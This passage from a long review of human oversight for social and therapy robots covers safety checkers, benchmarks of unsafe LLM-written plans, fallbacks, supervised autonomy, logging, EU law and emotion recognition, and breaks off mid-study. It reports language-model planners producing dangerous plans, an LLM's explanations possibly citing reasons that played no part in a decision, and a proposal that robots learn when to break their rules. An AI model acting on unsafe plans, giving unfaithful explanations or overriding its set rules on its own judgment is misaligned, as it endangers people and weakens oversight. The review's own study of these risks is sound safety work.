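If R is below a threshold, the robot carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

The middle term is largest when the model is undecided, and the last term, the variance of the two probabilities, is largest when the model is certain, so they partly cancel out. R always rises when *p* rises, so any threshold on R blocks exactly the same tasks as a suitable threshold on *p* alone. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 on R corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.7 on *p*. The only symbolic part of the governor is comparing R with the threshold, so it has no set of rules that could conflict or that a lawyer could review.

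On 2,782 descriptions not used in training, the model recognised 866 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones (67%) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). The study did not compare it with any other method. The model's error on descriptions it had not trained on rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 as training continued, so it was memorising examples instead of learning to generalise.

The robot-arm trials also used simulated task descriptions. Such a governor can use only the information in the description. "Hand over the cup" is the same description whether the cup is empty or full of boiling water, and whether the person receiving it is an adult or a toddler. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut intend their governor to supplement controllers that use sensors to detect physical hazards.

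### How often model-written plans are unsafe

A checker is useful only if the planner makes dangerous plans. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how often planners do this on DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. In one task, a person asks the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table completes the task but leaves it within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The model receives the facts about the room but no list of dangers. A program then checks the plan step by step and records a danger if, for example, the knife goes on the table while a child is near it. No AI judge is involved, so the same plan always gets the same result.

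Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but its plan was dangerous in more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest: 81.4% of its workable plans were safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates overstate the danger in an ordinary task, because the researchers chose tasks that a panel of models had found difficult. On the other hand, the task descriptions contained little irrelevant information, and when the researchers added actions unrelated to the danger, the share of safe plans fell by 18.6 percentage points on average.

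They also separated the ability to plan from the ability to avoid danger. The share of tasks that a model completes safely is close to the product of two rates:

S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks for which the plan works. SI, or safety intention, is the share of plans that avoid the danger, whether or not they would work. Among the models with published weights, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but SI stayed between 38% and 57%. From Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, F rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while SI rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The larger model completes more tasks safely mainly because more of its plans work. Three commercial reasoning models had a higher SI, between 71% and 81%, though Zhang and colleagues could not determine which part of the models' training was responsible.

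Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAFERELBENCH*, studied dangers that depend on how objects are arranged. If a vase stands on a box, the robot has to remove the vase before it moves the box. A check on the final state could miss a failure to do this, since the box may end up in the right place after the vase has fallen. The researchers therefore checked whether the robot had met each safety condition before the risky step. In simulated housework, seven models completed 52% to 73% of such tasks, but only 16% to 40% safely.

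Most of the models completed between 83% and 94% of the comparison tasks without these arrangements, and the best completed 91% safely. The comparison is less clear for dangers involving containers, where GPT-5.4 safely completed 34% of the tasks with the risky arrangement and only 3% without it, because the comparison tasks contained other hazards. Adding safety advice to the instructions helped some models but made others so cautious that they completed fewer tasks.

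Both studies tested models as planners, so they measure how much a checker would have to catch. A model that overlooks a danger while planning might still recognise it when asked to check the finished plan. GPT-5.5 caught about two thirds of the unsafe plans when Chen and colleagues used it in this way. But a checker built on the same model as the planner may miss the same dangers, and neither study tested how often that happens.

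### From housework to conversation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from household tasks in simulators, generated pictures or written descriptions. The physical trials were a few demonstrations, such as the two with RoboSafe's arm. None of these studies tested a robot in conversation with a person, and Yang and colleagues note that their simulations leave out people. The studies therefore do not establish whether a model that can avoid physical hazards, such as napkins near a stove, can also recognise social harms, such as a humiliating joke.

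Sinha and colleagues use the term "content safety" for hazards in what a robot expresses, such as a rude remark, an inappropriate gesture or an eye roll. A language model can assess a written sentence more easily than a gesture, because it doesn't need a camera. The checker could receive the sentence the robot is about to speak, the last few exchanges and a therapist's list of topics to avoid. It would also need facts about the listener, since a remark that amuses one child can hurt another.

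DESPITE provides the closest evidence, because some of its dangers are breaches of privacy or social norms. In one task, a delivery robot interrupts a church service when it should wait. Such dangers made up 18.4% of the tasks that the models found easiest to complete safely and 40.0% of those they found hardest, although the plans were shorter. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a robot's sensors can detect a spill or a collision, but not the expectation that one does not interrupt a service. If the same pattern holds for speech, a social robot's checker would be weakest on the limits that matter most in its work.

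Constitutions generated from household pictures contain rules about conversation, but these may not fit a social robot. One set of 64 rules from Sermanet and colleagues requires the robot to "communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions". A therapy robot that applied this literally would ask the child's permission before every wave. A therapist could quickly rewrite the rule, but someone would then have to test it on many real exchanges to find out how the model interprets the new wording.

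## What the robot does when a check fails

When a check blocks an action, the robot needs a replacement, called its fallback behaviour. The DREAM specification provided for one fallback, neutral interaction followed by a call for help, but designers can choose from at least six. These differ mainly in how much they interrupt the session.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the action | A smaller or slower version stays within the limit | The robot waves more slowly because the child has leaned forward |
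| Substitute another action | The action is wrong but its purpose is acceptable | The robot offers a different game instead of repeating a prompt |
| Pause in a neutral behaviour | The situation is unclear and may resolve itself in seconds | The child has turned round to talk to the therapist |
| Refuse and say why | A person has asked for something the robot must not do | A child tells the robot to hit another child |
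| Ask a person | The robot cannot judge, and someone who can is able to answer in time | The software cannot tell laughing from crying |
| Stop | Further movement could injure someone, or the robot's own controls have failed | A child's finger is caught in the robot's arm |

The robot should normally use the mildest response that solves the problem. Changing an action works best when it breaks a limit on a quantity such as speed. The robot can slow down a wave that is too fast, but it has to drop a humiliating joke because the problem is the content. Any substitute must pass the same checks as the original action. The robot also needs a cap on the number of substitutes it tries, perhaps two, or a child may be left waiting while it rejects one after another.

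Sometimes the robot has no time for a mild response such as asking a supervisor. If the supervisor has three seconds to answer, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres before the answer is due. The robot therefore has to prevent collisions by itself and ask for help afterwards.

### Freezing and cutting the power

Esteban and colleagues think a frozen robot may look unnatural to a child. They cite no experiment for this, but the therapy tasks suggest why freezing would be a problem. If the robot freezes with its arm raised after saying "Do like me!", the child may think the task is to keep an arm in the air. In the turn-taking games, the child earned praise for waiting without touching the screen while the robot made its move. A child who had learned this well might wait indefinitely for a frozen robot.

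A neutral behaviour avoids this only if it has no meaning in the current task. *The DREAM Dataset*, by Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues (2020), describes a joint-attention exercise in which the robot's only cue was to look at an object. A child in that exercise might take a casual glance as an instruction, follow it correctly and get no praise. Therapists would therefore have to define neutral behaviour separately for each task. For joint attention, the robot could lower its arms, look at the child and keep blinking. If the pause lasted more than a few seconds, it could say that it needed a moment.

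Cutting power to a robot that must balance makes it fall over, and the danger grows with the robot's size. NAO weighs about 5.5 kilograms and is 58 centimetres tall, so if its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 16 joules. Neura Robotics' two-legged robot weighs 80 kilograms, and if its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases about 700 joules, more than 40 times as much. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Neura's robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault. If it cannot, it collapses onto itself, like a building in a controlled demolition.

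A humanoid robot at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing showed what can happen when the fallback is inadequate. It lost its remote connection during a live demonstration, fell onto its back and kept thrashing. A column in Mint reports that staff had to pin it down to switch it off. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, says the robot fell because the lost signal disabled its balance control. Neither account cites a technical investigation, so this explanation is provisional.

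While the robot was standing, it needed power to reach a stable posture. Seconds later, once it was on its back, cutting the power would have been the safest choice. A stop function therefore has to take the robot's posture into account. It also has to run on the robot itself, because a fallback that depends on a wireless link stops working if the link fails.

A safe posture can also look strange. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling is a sensible precaution because it lowers the robot's centre of mass, but the article compares it to cowering. This hardly matters in a warehouse. A child, however, might think the robot was afraid of them, so a social robot would need to explain the movement or use a less dramatic one, such as sitting down.

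### Refusing a request

A robot that silently ignores a request looks broken, and the person will probably repeat the request. If the robot instead refuses and explains why, the person knows that it understood and that asking again will not help, though the refusal can offend them.

In the doctoral thesis *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) studied how robots should refuse requests. The experiments draw on politeness theory, in which "face" is roughly the respect people expect from others. Any refusal threatens the face of the person who made the request, and a blunt one threatens it more.

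Participants watched videos in which people gave a robot improper commands and the robot refused. The commands differed in how seriously they broke a norm, and the refusals differed in how strongly they threatened the person's face, or public self-image. Participants rated how harsh, direct, polite and likeable the robot was. Jackson concluded that a robot should refuse mildly when the breach is minor and firmly when it is serious. If a child asks for the answer to a puzzle, the robot could say "I'd like to see you try first." If the child tells it to hit someone, "No, that would hurt her" is better than an apology.

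A follow-up experiment with NAO also varied the apparent gender of the robot and the gender of the person giving the command. Both affected how much participants liked the robot, and the pattern differed between male and female participants, so one fixed set of phrases will not suit everyone. Participants judged refusals addressed to somebody else, which may feel different from being refused directly.

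A robot can do harm before it refuses a command. If someone says "Throw the cup at him" and there are two cups on the table, a robot that handles ambiguity separately from ethics might ask, "The red cup or the blue one?" The question implies that the robot will throw a cup once it knows which one.

Jackson tested the effect of such clarification questions first with written scenarios and then with videos. In the video experiment, participants answered the same survey questions before and after watching. One group saw a robot ask for clarification of a command that broke a norm, and a control group did not. The thesis reports how much the changes in the two groups' answers differed, measured in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference.

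| Survey question | Difference between the groups, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| First | 0.45 to 1.51 standard deviations |
| Second | 0.49 to 1.60 standard deviations |

By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so even the lower ends are close to medium. Participants shifted towards applying the norm less strictly. This is good evidence that a careless question can change people's stated judgements. The experiment did not measure whether it changes what they do later.

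Jackson also developed and tested an algorithm that makes the robot consider whether a command is permissible before asking what it means. An oversight component can use the same order. When a request is ambiguous, the component should check each possible meaning before the robot speaks. If all are forbidden, the robot should refuse. If only some are, its question should mention only the permitted ones. The robot that asked "The ball or the drum?" in the conformal prediction example would also need this check, in case the child wanted to throw the object at somebody.

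When the robot asks the therapist for help, the question should appear on the therapist's screen. If the robot asked aloud "Shall I carry on although she said no?", the child would learn that a refusal is open to negotiation.

### Supervised autonomy with SPARC

Under supervised autonomy, the robot routinely consults a person. Researchers have run two controlled studies of SPARC, which learns from the supervisor's corrections.

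Senft, Baxter and colleagues tested this approach in *SPARC*, with ten members of a robotics research group as supervisors. A NAO robot played the child and sorted pictures of happy and sad faces on a touchscreen. A second NAO could prompt it, praise it, respond supportively to a mistake or wait. The "child" had hidden levels of engagement and motivation, and too much encouragement could frustrate it, so supervisors could not simply praise it all the time.

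The software proposed an action two seconds after the "child" made a move, or when nothing had happened for five seconds. The supervisor then had three seconds, counted down on the screen, to choose a different one. After each decision, the software retrained a small neural network on all the decisions so far.

Each supervisor spent ten minutes with this learning robot and ten minutes with one that proposed random actions. Half started with the learning robot.

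| Order | Proposals overruled, first session | Proposals overruled, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Learning robot first | 31% (learning) | 68% (random) |
| Random robot first | 50% (random) | 46% (learning) |

The "child" did about equally well with either robot, and supervisors rated the workload lighter with the learning robot. However, random proposals are a weak baseline. For the group that started with them, the drop from 50% to 46% was too small to distinguish from chance.

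If the random robot proposed its four actions equally often and the supervisor wanted one particular action each time, the supervisor would have overruled about 75% of its proposals. In their first session, supervisors overruled only half. They may have found more than one action acceptable, or they may have let some poor ones pass while learning the task. The recorded decisions do not show which happened, because in both cases the supervisor did nothing.

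In the second study, *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017), 40 people, most of whom knew little about robots or machine learning, taught a simulated robot to bake a cake in six steps. The kitchen had more than 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt. With SPARC, the robot indicated its next action by looking at an object, and the teacher had two seconds to correct it. With the alternative, interactive reinforcement learning, the robot acted first and the teacher then rewarded or penalised the result. Teachers could also hint at which object this robot should use, but they could not veto an action.

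Every participant used both methods, with three sessions each. SPARC did better on nearly every measure:

- Participants taught the complete task in 79 of the 120 SPARC sessions. Only five of the 40 people managed it with the other method.
- For those who used SPARC first, the average workload score was 8.95, compared with 12.9 for those who used the other method first. Lower scores mean less work.
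- In the last SPARC session, more than half of the participants taught the robot without a single failed attempt.
- 38 of the 40 preferred SPARC, and half of all participants explained their preference in terms of control.

An expert who followed the best possible strategy still had an average of 3.2 failures with the other method and none with SPARC. This matters in therapy because a penalty teaches the robot only after the child has experienced the bad action, while a correction beforehand can prevent the action.

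Later field studies tested SPARC outside the laboratory. *LEADOR* (2021), which sets out a method for designing social robots together with their users, describes one study with a teacher and another with a fitness instructor. The instructor's robot behaved better on its own than one that followed rules based on expert advice. The teacher noticed that the robot rarely started certain actions, and selected them more often near the end of the training so that it would learn them. A person can therefore override a robot to teach it something, even when its proposal was not wrong.

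DREAM's public data omit the therapists' corrections, so the closest available figures for how often a therapist would overrule such a robot are from the first SPARC study. But those figures come from robotics researchers supervising a robot "child", and the rate in a clinic could easily be very different.

### Workload and inattention

Senft and colleagues point out that SPARC reduces the number of corrections the therapist has to make, but not the need to pay attention. If a robot makes a proposal every ten seconds, it makes 180 in half an hour. A therapist who has to overrule 31% of them makes about 56 corrections, which should be enough to keep them alert. If the robot improves until only 1% are wrong, the therapist has to catch about two, each within three seconds, and could more easily miss them.

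Missed corrections also teach the robot the wrong thing. In the second study, the software kept a score for each action in each situation and proposed the one with the highest score. An action earned a reward of 0.25 if the teacher let it pass, 0.5 if the teacher chose it, and nothing if the teacher rejected it.

Suppose each score starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, and the software ignores later steps. If a distracted therapist lets a wrong prompt pass three times, the prompt's score rises to 0.025, 0.048 and then 0.068. One correction gives the right action a score of 0.05, so the robot will still propose the wrong prompt next time. A second correction raises the right action's score to 0.095, and the robot then proposes that action instead.

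A simple remedy is to let the robot go ahead when nobody objects to a proposal that has passed every check, which keeps the session moving. If the proposal has failed a check, the robot should act on it only after explicit approval, and use the neutral behaviour if nobody responds. The software could also leave silent approvals out of its training data, though it would then learn more slowly.

The need for human attention limits how much work a robot saves. DREAM's trial used two therapists in both groups. In the robot group, one sat at the side of the table and the other sat behind the child to supervise the robot. In the comparison group, one sat at the side and the other played the robot's part. The review *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* also found little full autonomy. Therapists led the sessions in 10 studies and shared control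 with the robot in 9, and only 2 studies either used a fully autonomous robot or did not specify the arrangement.

### Should the child notice?

A therapist could overrule the robot openly or, as Esteban and colleagues suggest, use an agreed codeword to hide the correction from the child. An open correction teaches the child that robots make mistakes, as people do, while a hidden one keeps the game going and the robot believable as a partner. In the DREAM trial, the supervisor was positioned behind the child, so the child could not see the corrections.

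Whether the child should know about a correction could depend on the reason for it. If the therapist prefers one suitable prompt to another, the child loses nothing by not knowing. If the child has refused and the therapist stops the robot, it is better if the child can tell that the refusal worked. A child who only sees the game change may not learn that saying no has an effect. Hiding every correction would also make the robot seem more competent than it is, which is mildly deceptive.

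In a DREAM survey, 85% of respondents agreed that using social robots in therapy for children with autism is ethically acceptable, including 37% who strongly agreed. Only 26% agreed that robots could replace therapists in teaching skills to these children, including 8% who strongly agreed. The difference suggests that many people accept the robot partly because a therapist stays involved. But only 22% of respondents were parents of children with autism and 16% were therapists or teachers. The rest included psychology students and people involved in organisations, so the survey is a poor guide to the opinions of the families who would use the robot.

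A later survey, *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children*, asked 123 caregivers, professionals and autistic adults about a specific training programme with the robot Pepper. It found that 58% were highly accepting of the programme, but all the groups preferred the same kind of training on a tablet. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure is not evidence that acceptance has fallen. The preference for the tablet suggests that a robot has to offer enough to justify the extra supervision it needs.

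### What a log must contain

Suppose a child bursts into tears after a fourth prompt. The rules may have had no limit on prompts, or the software may have missed the child's refusal. Alternatively, the robot may have asked for help and received no answer, or the therapist may have approved the prompt. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an investigator can tell them apart only if the log contains:

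- the proposed action and its origin, such as the script, a learned model or a person's request
- the sensor data that each check used, with the time and the software's confidence
- the result of each check, with the version of the rules or model and any threshold
- the fallback behaviour, and whether the robot completed it
- the question put to a person, the answer and how long it took, with silence recorded as silence
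- the reason for any override, even if it is only one of a few buttons marked "distress", "safety", "better idea" or "teaching the robot"

Winfield and Jirotka's proposed "ethical black box" would record a robot's decisions together with what was happening around it. An aircraft's flight recorder similarly stores both technical data, sampled several times a second, and cockpit sounds. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe RoboTIPS, a project that set out to build an ethical black box.

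Webb and colleagues emphasise that the recorder is useful only as part of an investigation that also hears from witnesses and experts. They planned to test this by staging incidents in which a robot misbehaves and then holding mock inquiries with witnesses. They also want people to be able to ask the robot "why did you just do that?" and get a simple answer, but they would not treat that answer as neutral evidence. This is sensible, especially if a language model writes the answer, because the model could give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The explanation should come from the stored results of the checks.

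A complete recording of a therapy session contains detailed information about a vulnerable child. One compromise is for the robot to store its decisions permanently but keep only the last minute or so of video, and to save that video when a check fails or a person intervenes. This would miss incidents that neither the software nor the therapist detected at the time, so parents and therapists should also be able to save a recording afterwards.

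### Legal duties

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include therapy robots that are medical devices requiring outside certification and, generally, robots that infer emotions from people's faces or voices.

The manufacturer must design such a system so that supervisors can understand its limits, override its output and stop it with a button or similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which for a two-legged robot rules out simply cutting the power. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A two-second window in which silence counts as consent lets them override the robot but does little to counter this bias. The Act also requires automatic logs, and organisations that use these systems must assign supervision to people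 with suitable training and authority.

Since 2 February 2025, a separate rule has banned systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom robot that reads children's faces to detect distress would have to qualify for that exception.

Under the Act's original text, oversight of the high-risk uses it lists, including emotion recognition, was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and oversight of AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so anyone planning to use such a robot should confirm which dates are in force.

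China is considering a different kind of override, a one-click switch that turns off a humanoid's emotional behaviour. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft calls for the switch out of concern that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten human dignity. The switch could help a family whose child has become too attached to a robot. If someone used it mid-session, though, a friendly robot would suddenly become blank, which could disturb a child as much as freezing would. The robot should at least finish its sentence and say goodbye first.

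## Why ethical limits are harder to encode than technical ones

Refusing, pausing or calling a therapist only helps if a check flags the problem at the right moment. The check for an overheating motor triggers reliably because a sensor measures the motor's temperature, but no sensor measures cruelty or a breach of trust. SLEEC rules, consequence engines and language models work around this in different ways, but they share several difficulties.

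### Three situations for a social robot

The contributors to DREAM's 2019 white paper worked out what a social robot would need in three situations.

If someone tells a robot "Give me a drink", the request is ambiguous, and the robot can sensibly ask which drink. "Drive over a pedestrian" is just as ambiguous, but the robot should refuse outright rather than ask which pedestrian. To treat the two requests differently, it has to work out what the person wants and predict the effects of an action before carrying it out. Tone and setting matter too, since a child who shouts "Hit him!" may be talking to a character in a video game.

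The second situation is exposure therapy, which treats a phobia by gradually bringing the patient closer to the thing they fear. The patient accepts discomfort, or even distress, for a lasting benefit. A robot with a simple rule against distressing people would refuse to take part.

In the third case, a child tells a companion robot a secret and assumes the robot will keep it. Usually it should, but if the secret is that someone is abusing the child, the robot may have to tell the parents or the authorities, and telling the parents could be dangerous if one of them is the abuser. In 2019 the best available technology was crude keyword spotting, which often passed the data indiscriminately to the owners or managers of the service.

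| Situation | What the robot must perceive | What it must know | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Who is asking, what they intend and whom the action would affect | The likely effects of the action, and the law and customs that apply | Whether to obey, ask a question or refuse |
| Exposure therapy | How frightened the patient is, and whether the fear is rising or falling | The goal and steps of the therapy, and how this patient usually responds | Whether to continue, ease off, stop or call an expert |
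| A child's secret | What the child said and how the child feels | What the secret implies, and who could help or do harm if they knew | Whether to tell anyone, whom to tell and how to reach them |

For a hot motor, the same three columns would contain a temperature, a threshold and an instruction to reduce the joint's stiffness.

A robot can also make the right decision and express it badly. NAO and Pepper cannot move their faces, so people may misread their intentions. When they refuse a request, they cannot soften the refusal with a smile as a nurse would, and have to rely on words, voice and posture.

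### Recognising distress

Two of the three situations require the robot to recognise how someone feels. DREAM's software for classifying facial expressions was right 63.71% of the time in real-life conditions. The team found it hard to separate emotions because children tend to show several at once. The white paper's contributors attributed the weakness of such software in general to its training data, which mostly showed people acting out emotions.

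Researchers have since trained models on large collections of everyday images and video, and the results have improved. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists results on DFEW, a test with about 16,000 video clips. A method from 2015 recognises 53.5% of the expressions, and one from 2021 recognises 65.7%. The best, a 2024 method that also uses sound, recognises 77.5%.

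These models were trained mostly on data from adults. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five widely used models on children. The table combines their results with the best scores in the review by Georgiou and colleagues.

| Material | Expressions recognised |
|---|---|
| Video of people in a laboratory | 92.5% |
| Everyday video, DFEW | 77.5% |
| Everyday video, FERV39k | 52.6% |
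| Posed studio photographs of children | 66% to 96% |
| More natural photographs of children | 49% to 64% |
| Video of children reacting spontaneously | 30% to 42% |

For the last row, a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 34%. These figures can't be compared directly with DREAM's 63.71%, because the faces and the lists of emotions differ. Among these figures, though, accuracy falls as the material becomes more like a therapy session.

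Some of the errors would matter a great deal to an oversight component. On the more natural photographs, the five models on average labelled 56% of the frightened faces as surprised and 38% as frightened. They recognised 69% of expressions when the child's mouth was closed but 46% when it was open, as it is when a child is talking or crying.

Much of the problem comes from the last stage of the models, which turns facial features into the name of an emotion. When Hallmen and colleagues readjusted only that stage, using pictures of a few dozen children, accuracy on the two largest sets of photographs rose by 13 to 28 percentage points. The gain did not carry over to other collections, so a clinic would probably have to collect and label pictures of its own patients.

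Published accuracy figures can also be misleading. Bhattacharjee, Srinet and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism*, filmed 15 autistic children while a NAO robot called their names, and report an accuracy of 96.2%. But two existing emotion models supplied the training labels, so the figure mostly measures how closely the new model's output matches theirs. A psychologist checked the labelling method on only 61 images from another collection, and its labels matched the psychologist's on 55 of them. The children played freely, and the software found a usable face in only 39.5% of the frames, so an oversight component would have had no expression to check in the rest.

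Manufacturers' claims are even harder to assess. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), UBTech's new companion robot recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, but the article does not describe the test. Two people labelling the same picture in AffectNet, a collection of everyday images, chose the same emotion only 60.7% of the time, so 90% accuracy on a longer list of emotions is hard to interpret.

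General vision-language models did no better. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 20 of them on about 11,000 images. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.55% of the time and did much better on happy faces than on frightened ones. Newer models have replaced all 20.

### Feelings that do not show

Even a robot that recognised expressions perfectly could misjudge how a child feels, because a child can smile from embarrassment or keep a blank face while frightened. Georgiou and colleagues therefore distinguish recognising an expression from inferring the state behind it, which usually takes other signals and some knowledge of the context.

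In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how well people's faces reveal that they think a robot has made a mistake. Forty participants each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant comments. After replying to each remark, participants pressed a button to say whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. The researchers then trained models to predict the button presses from video of the participants' faces.

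The best model scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same method scored 0.78 on short clips of obviously confused people, so it could recognise confusion when people showed it. Seventeen human raters watched 20 of the exchanges without sound. They were right 56% of the time on average, and they did not agree with one another. Often the participants had noticed a mistake but hadn't shown it.

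The participants may have been less inclined to frown because they had a button. A bad recipe is also not frightening, so real distress is probably easier to see. But a polite or withdrawn child who wants to stop may look much like one who doesn't, even to a better camera.

### Why most alarms would be false

Distress is also rare in a well-run session, so most of a distress detector's alarms would be false, as PlanGuard's would be if few plans were unsafe. Suppose a robot assesses 1,000 moments, and the child is distressed in 20 of them. The detector catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980.

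| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child distressed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Child not distressed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are right. If each moment lasts ten seconds, the robot raises an alarm about every minute and a half, and a therapist would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. To make half the alarms right without missing more distress, the designers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 10% to about 1.6%.

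One remedy is for the robot to ask the person, as in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025), where a robot that suspects from someone's reactions that it has made a mistake pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" Suppose a child's answers confirm 80% of the real alarms and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones. About 13 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so more than half are right. However, the robot has asked 114 questions and still misses 7 of the 20 distressed moments, and a child who has stopped talking may not answer at all.

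False alarms may also affect some children more than others. In *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children* (Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues, 2025), a NAO robot showed children pictures and asked for stories about them, which a vision-language model assessed for signs of poor mental wellbeing. The model raised significantly more false alarms for girls. If a robot made similar errors and stopped a game whenever it detected distress, girls would get to play less.

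Technical checks also raise false alarms, as the stopping monitor for the Unitree G1 did, but engineers can calibrate them by making a robot brake thousands of times and recording whether it falls. They can't calibrate a distress detector by repeatedly frightening children, and even with enough recordings, someone would still have to judge which children had really been frightened.

### Distress now and benefit later

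Suppose the robot could measure distress perfectly. In exposure therapy, it would still have to know when distress is acceptable.

Suppose a patient who is afraid of dogs has six weekly therapy sessions, each causing 5 points of distress, and the reduced fear is then worth 2 points a week. The benefit takes 15 weeks after the last session to match the 30 points of distress. A robot that adds up the consequences over any shorter period will not start the therapy, and the consequence engines built so far look only seconds ahead. If the therapy has only an even chance of working, the expected benefit falls to 1 point a week and takes 30 weeks to match the distress.

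A longer horizon creates the opposite problem. With these numbers, a benefit lasting more than 50 weeks would justify even 100 points of distress, and the same calculation could justify making a child continue after a refusal. Exposure therapy differs from coercion because the patient has agreed to it and can stop it, but the calculation includes neither fact.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, use the example of a killer robot to show that any time limit on which effects count is arbitrary. If only immediate effects count, the robot can arrange for its victim to die a week later. Extending the limit to a month or a year only means the robot has to delay the death for longer. They note that classical ethics avoids part of this problem by judging mainly what a person intends. This is little help to a programmer, who would first have to determine what it means for a robot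 to intend something.

It can also be right to help someone less. Arnold and Scheutz's *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* describes a vehicle for young patients that could prevent every collision automatically. The patient would be comfortable but would not learn to steer, so therapists have the system hold back some of its help. The system works just as well if the child knows this.

In each of these cases, a person who knows the patient chose how far ahead to look and how much suffering to accept. A robot can apply those choices if they are stated in a form it can check. For the patient afraid of dogs, the therapist could start each step, set a time limit and ask for a fear rating from 0 to 10. The robot would stop at a rating of 8 or as soon as the patient says an agreed word. It would not need to detect distress or judge when suffering is worthwhile, but it could only deliver the steps the therapist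 had planned.

### Whose interests and whose norms

The third situation is difficult even if the robot understands the secret and can predict the consequences of telling someone, because it still has to know whose interests come first.

Arnold and Scheutz write that a care robot might be working for the person in front of it, the clinic, the relatives who bought it, or the wider community. A human therapist has professional boundaries that tell patients roughly what to expect, but a robot has no such role. Some people may treat it as a witness with moral authority, and others as a tool of whoever controls it from a distance. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that when these parties' interests conflict, the robot may have to withdraw from the private conversation so that the people or institutions concerned can speak for themselves.

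Experts disagree about much simpler cases, as the interviews on the rehabilitation robot's data-sharing rule showed. Designers can't settle the disagreement by choosing numbers. Génova and colleagues imagine a childcare robot that weighs the pleasure of a game against the pleasure of a sweet, and both against health and education. Someone has to assign each a weight, and no measurement can show that the weight is right. The 26 °C limit for a "too warm" room is also a choice, but everyone agrees on what a thermometer measures.

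Copying good human conduct is not a complete answer either, because people may judge a robot by different standards. In a 2015 study, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human if it did nothing. DREAM's contributors concluded that people may want robots to be pragmatic and humans to be empathetic. In Jackson's later experiments on refusals, the robot's apparent gender affected how much people liked it, which suggests that there may be no single standard even for robots.

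A written dilemma about life and death is weak evidence about how a therapy robot should treat a six-year-old. People's expectations also don't justify a robot's behavior. If most people expected robots to pass on every secret, children would still have an interest in privacy. The findings do show that designers cannot simply adopt the professional code of nurses or teachers and assume that patients will accept it from a machine. Designers have to find out what the robot's own users expect and tell them how it will behave.

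### Exceptions nobody wrote down

Sooner or later, a robot will face a case that the writers of its limits did not foresee. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2022) argue in *Immune moral models?* that rules can guarantee ethical behaviour only in a closed system, where the designers can work out every possible state in advance. A care home, unlike a board game, is not a closed system.

People cope with incomplete rules partly by breaking them. Ramanayake and colleagues cite research in which 60% of reported cases of rule-breaking at work were meant to help someone else, such as a customer or a colleague. Emergency medical staff were likely to depart from protocols that did not match a patient's immediate needs.

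A care robot, for example, may have to respect an old man's privacy and also keep him safe. If he is lying still, the robot may be unable to tell whether he is asleep or unconscious. A programmer could add an exception that lets the robot check on him after ten minutes without movement, but someone would still have to foresee the next exception. One proposal is for the robot to learn when breaking a rule does enough good to justify it.

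In one study, 156 people imagined volunteering at a vaccination centre during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could either follow the official order of priority or give some doses to celebrities, who would persuade others to get vaccinated.

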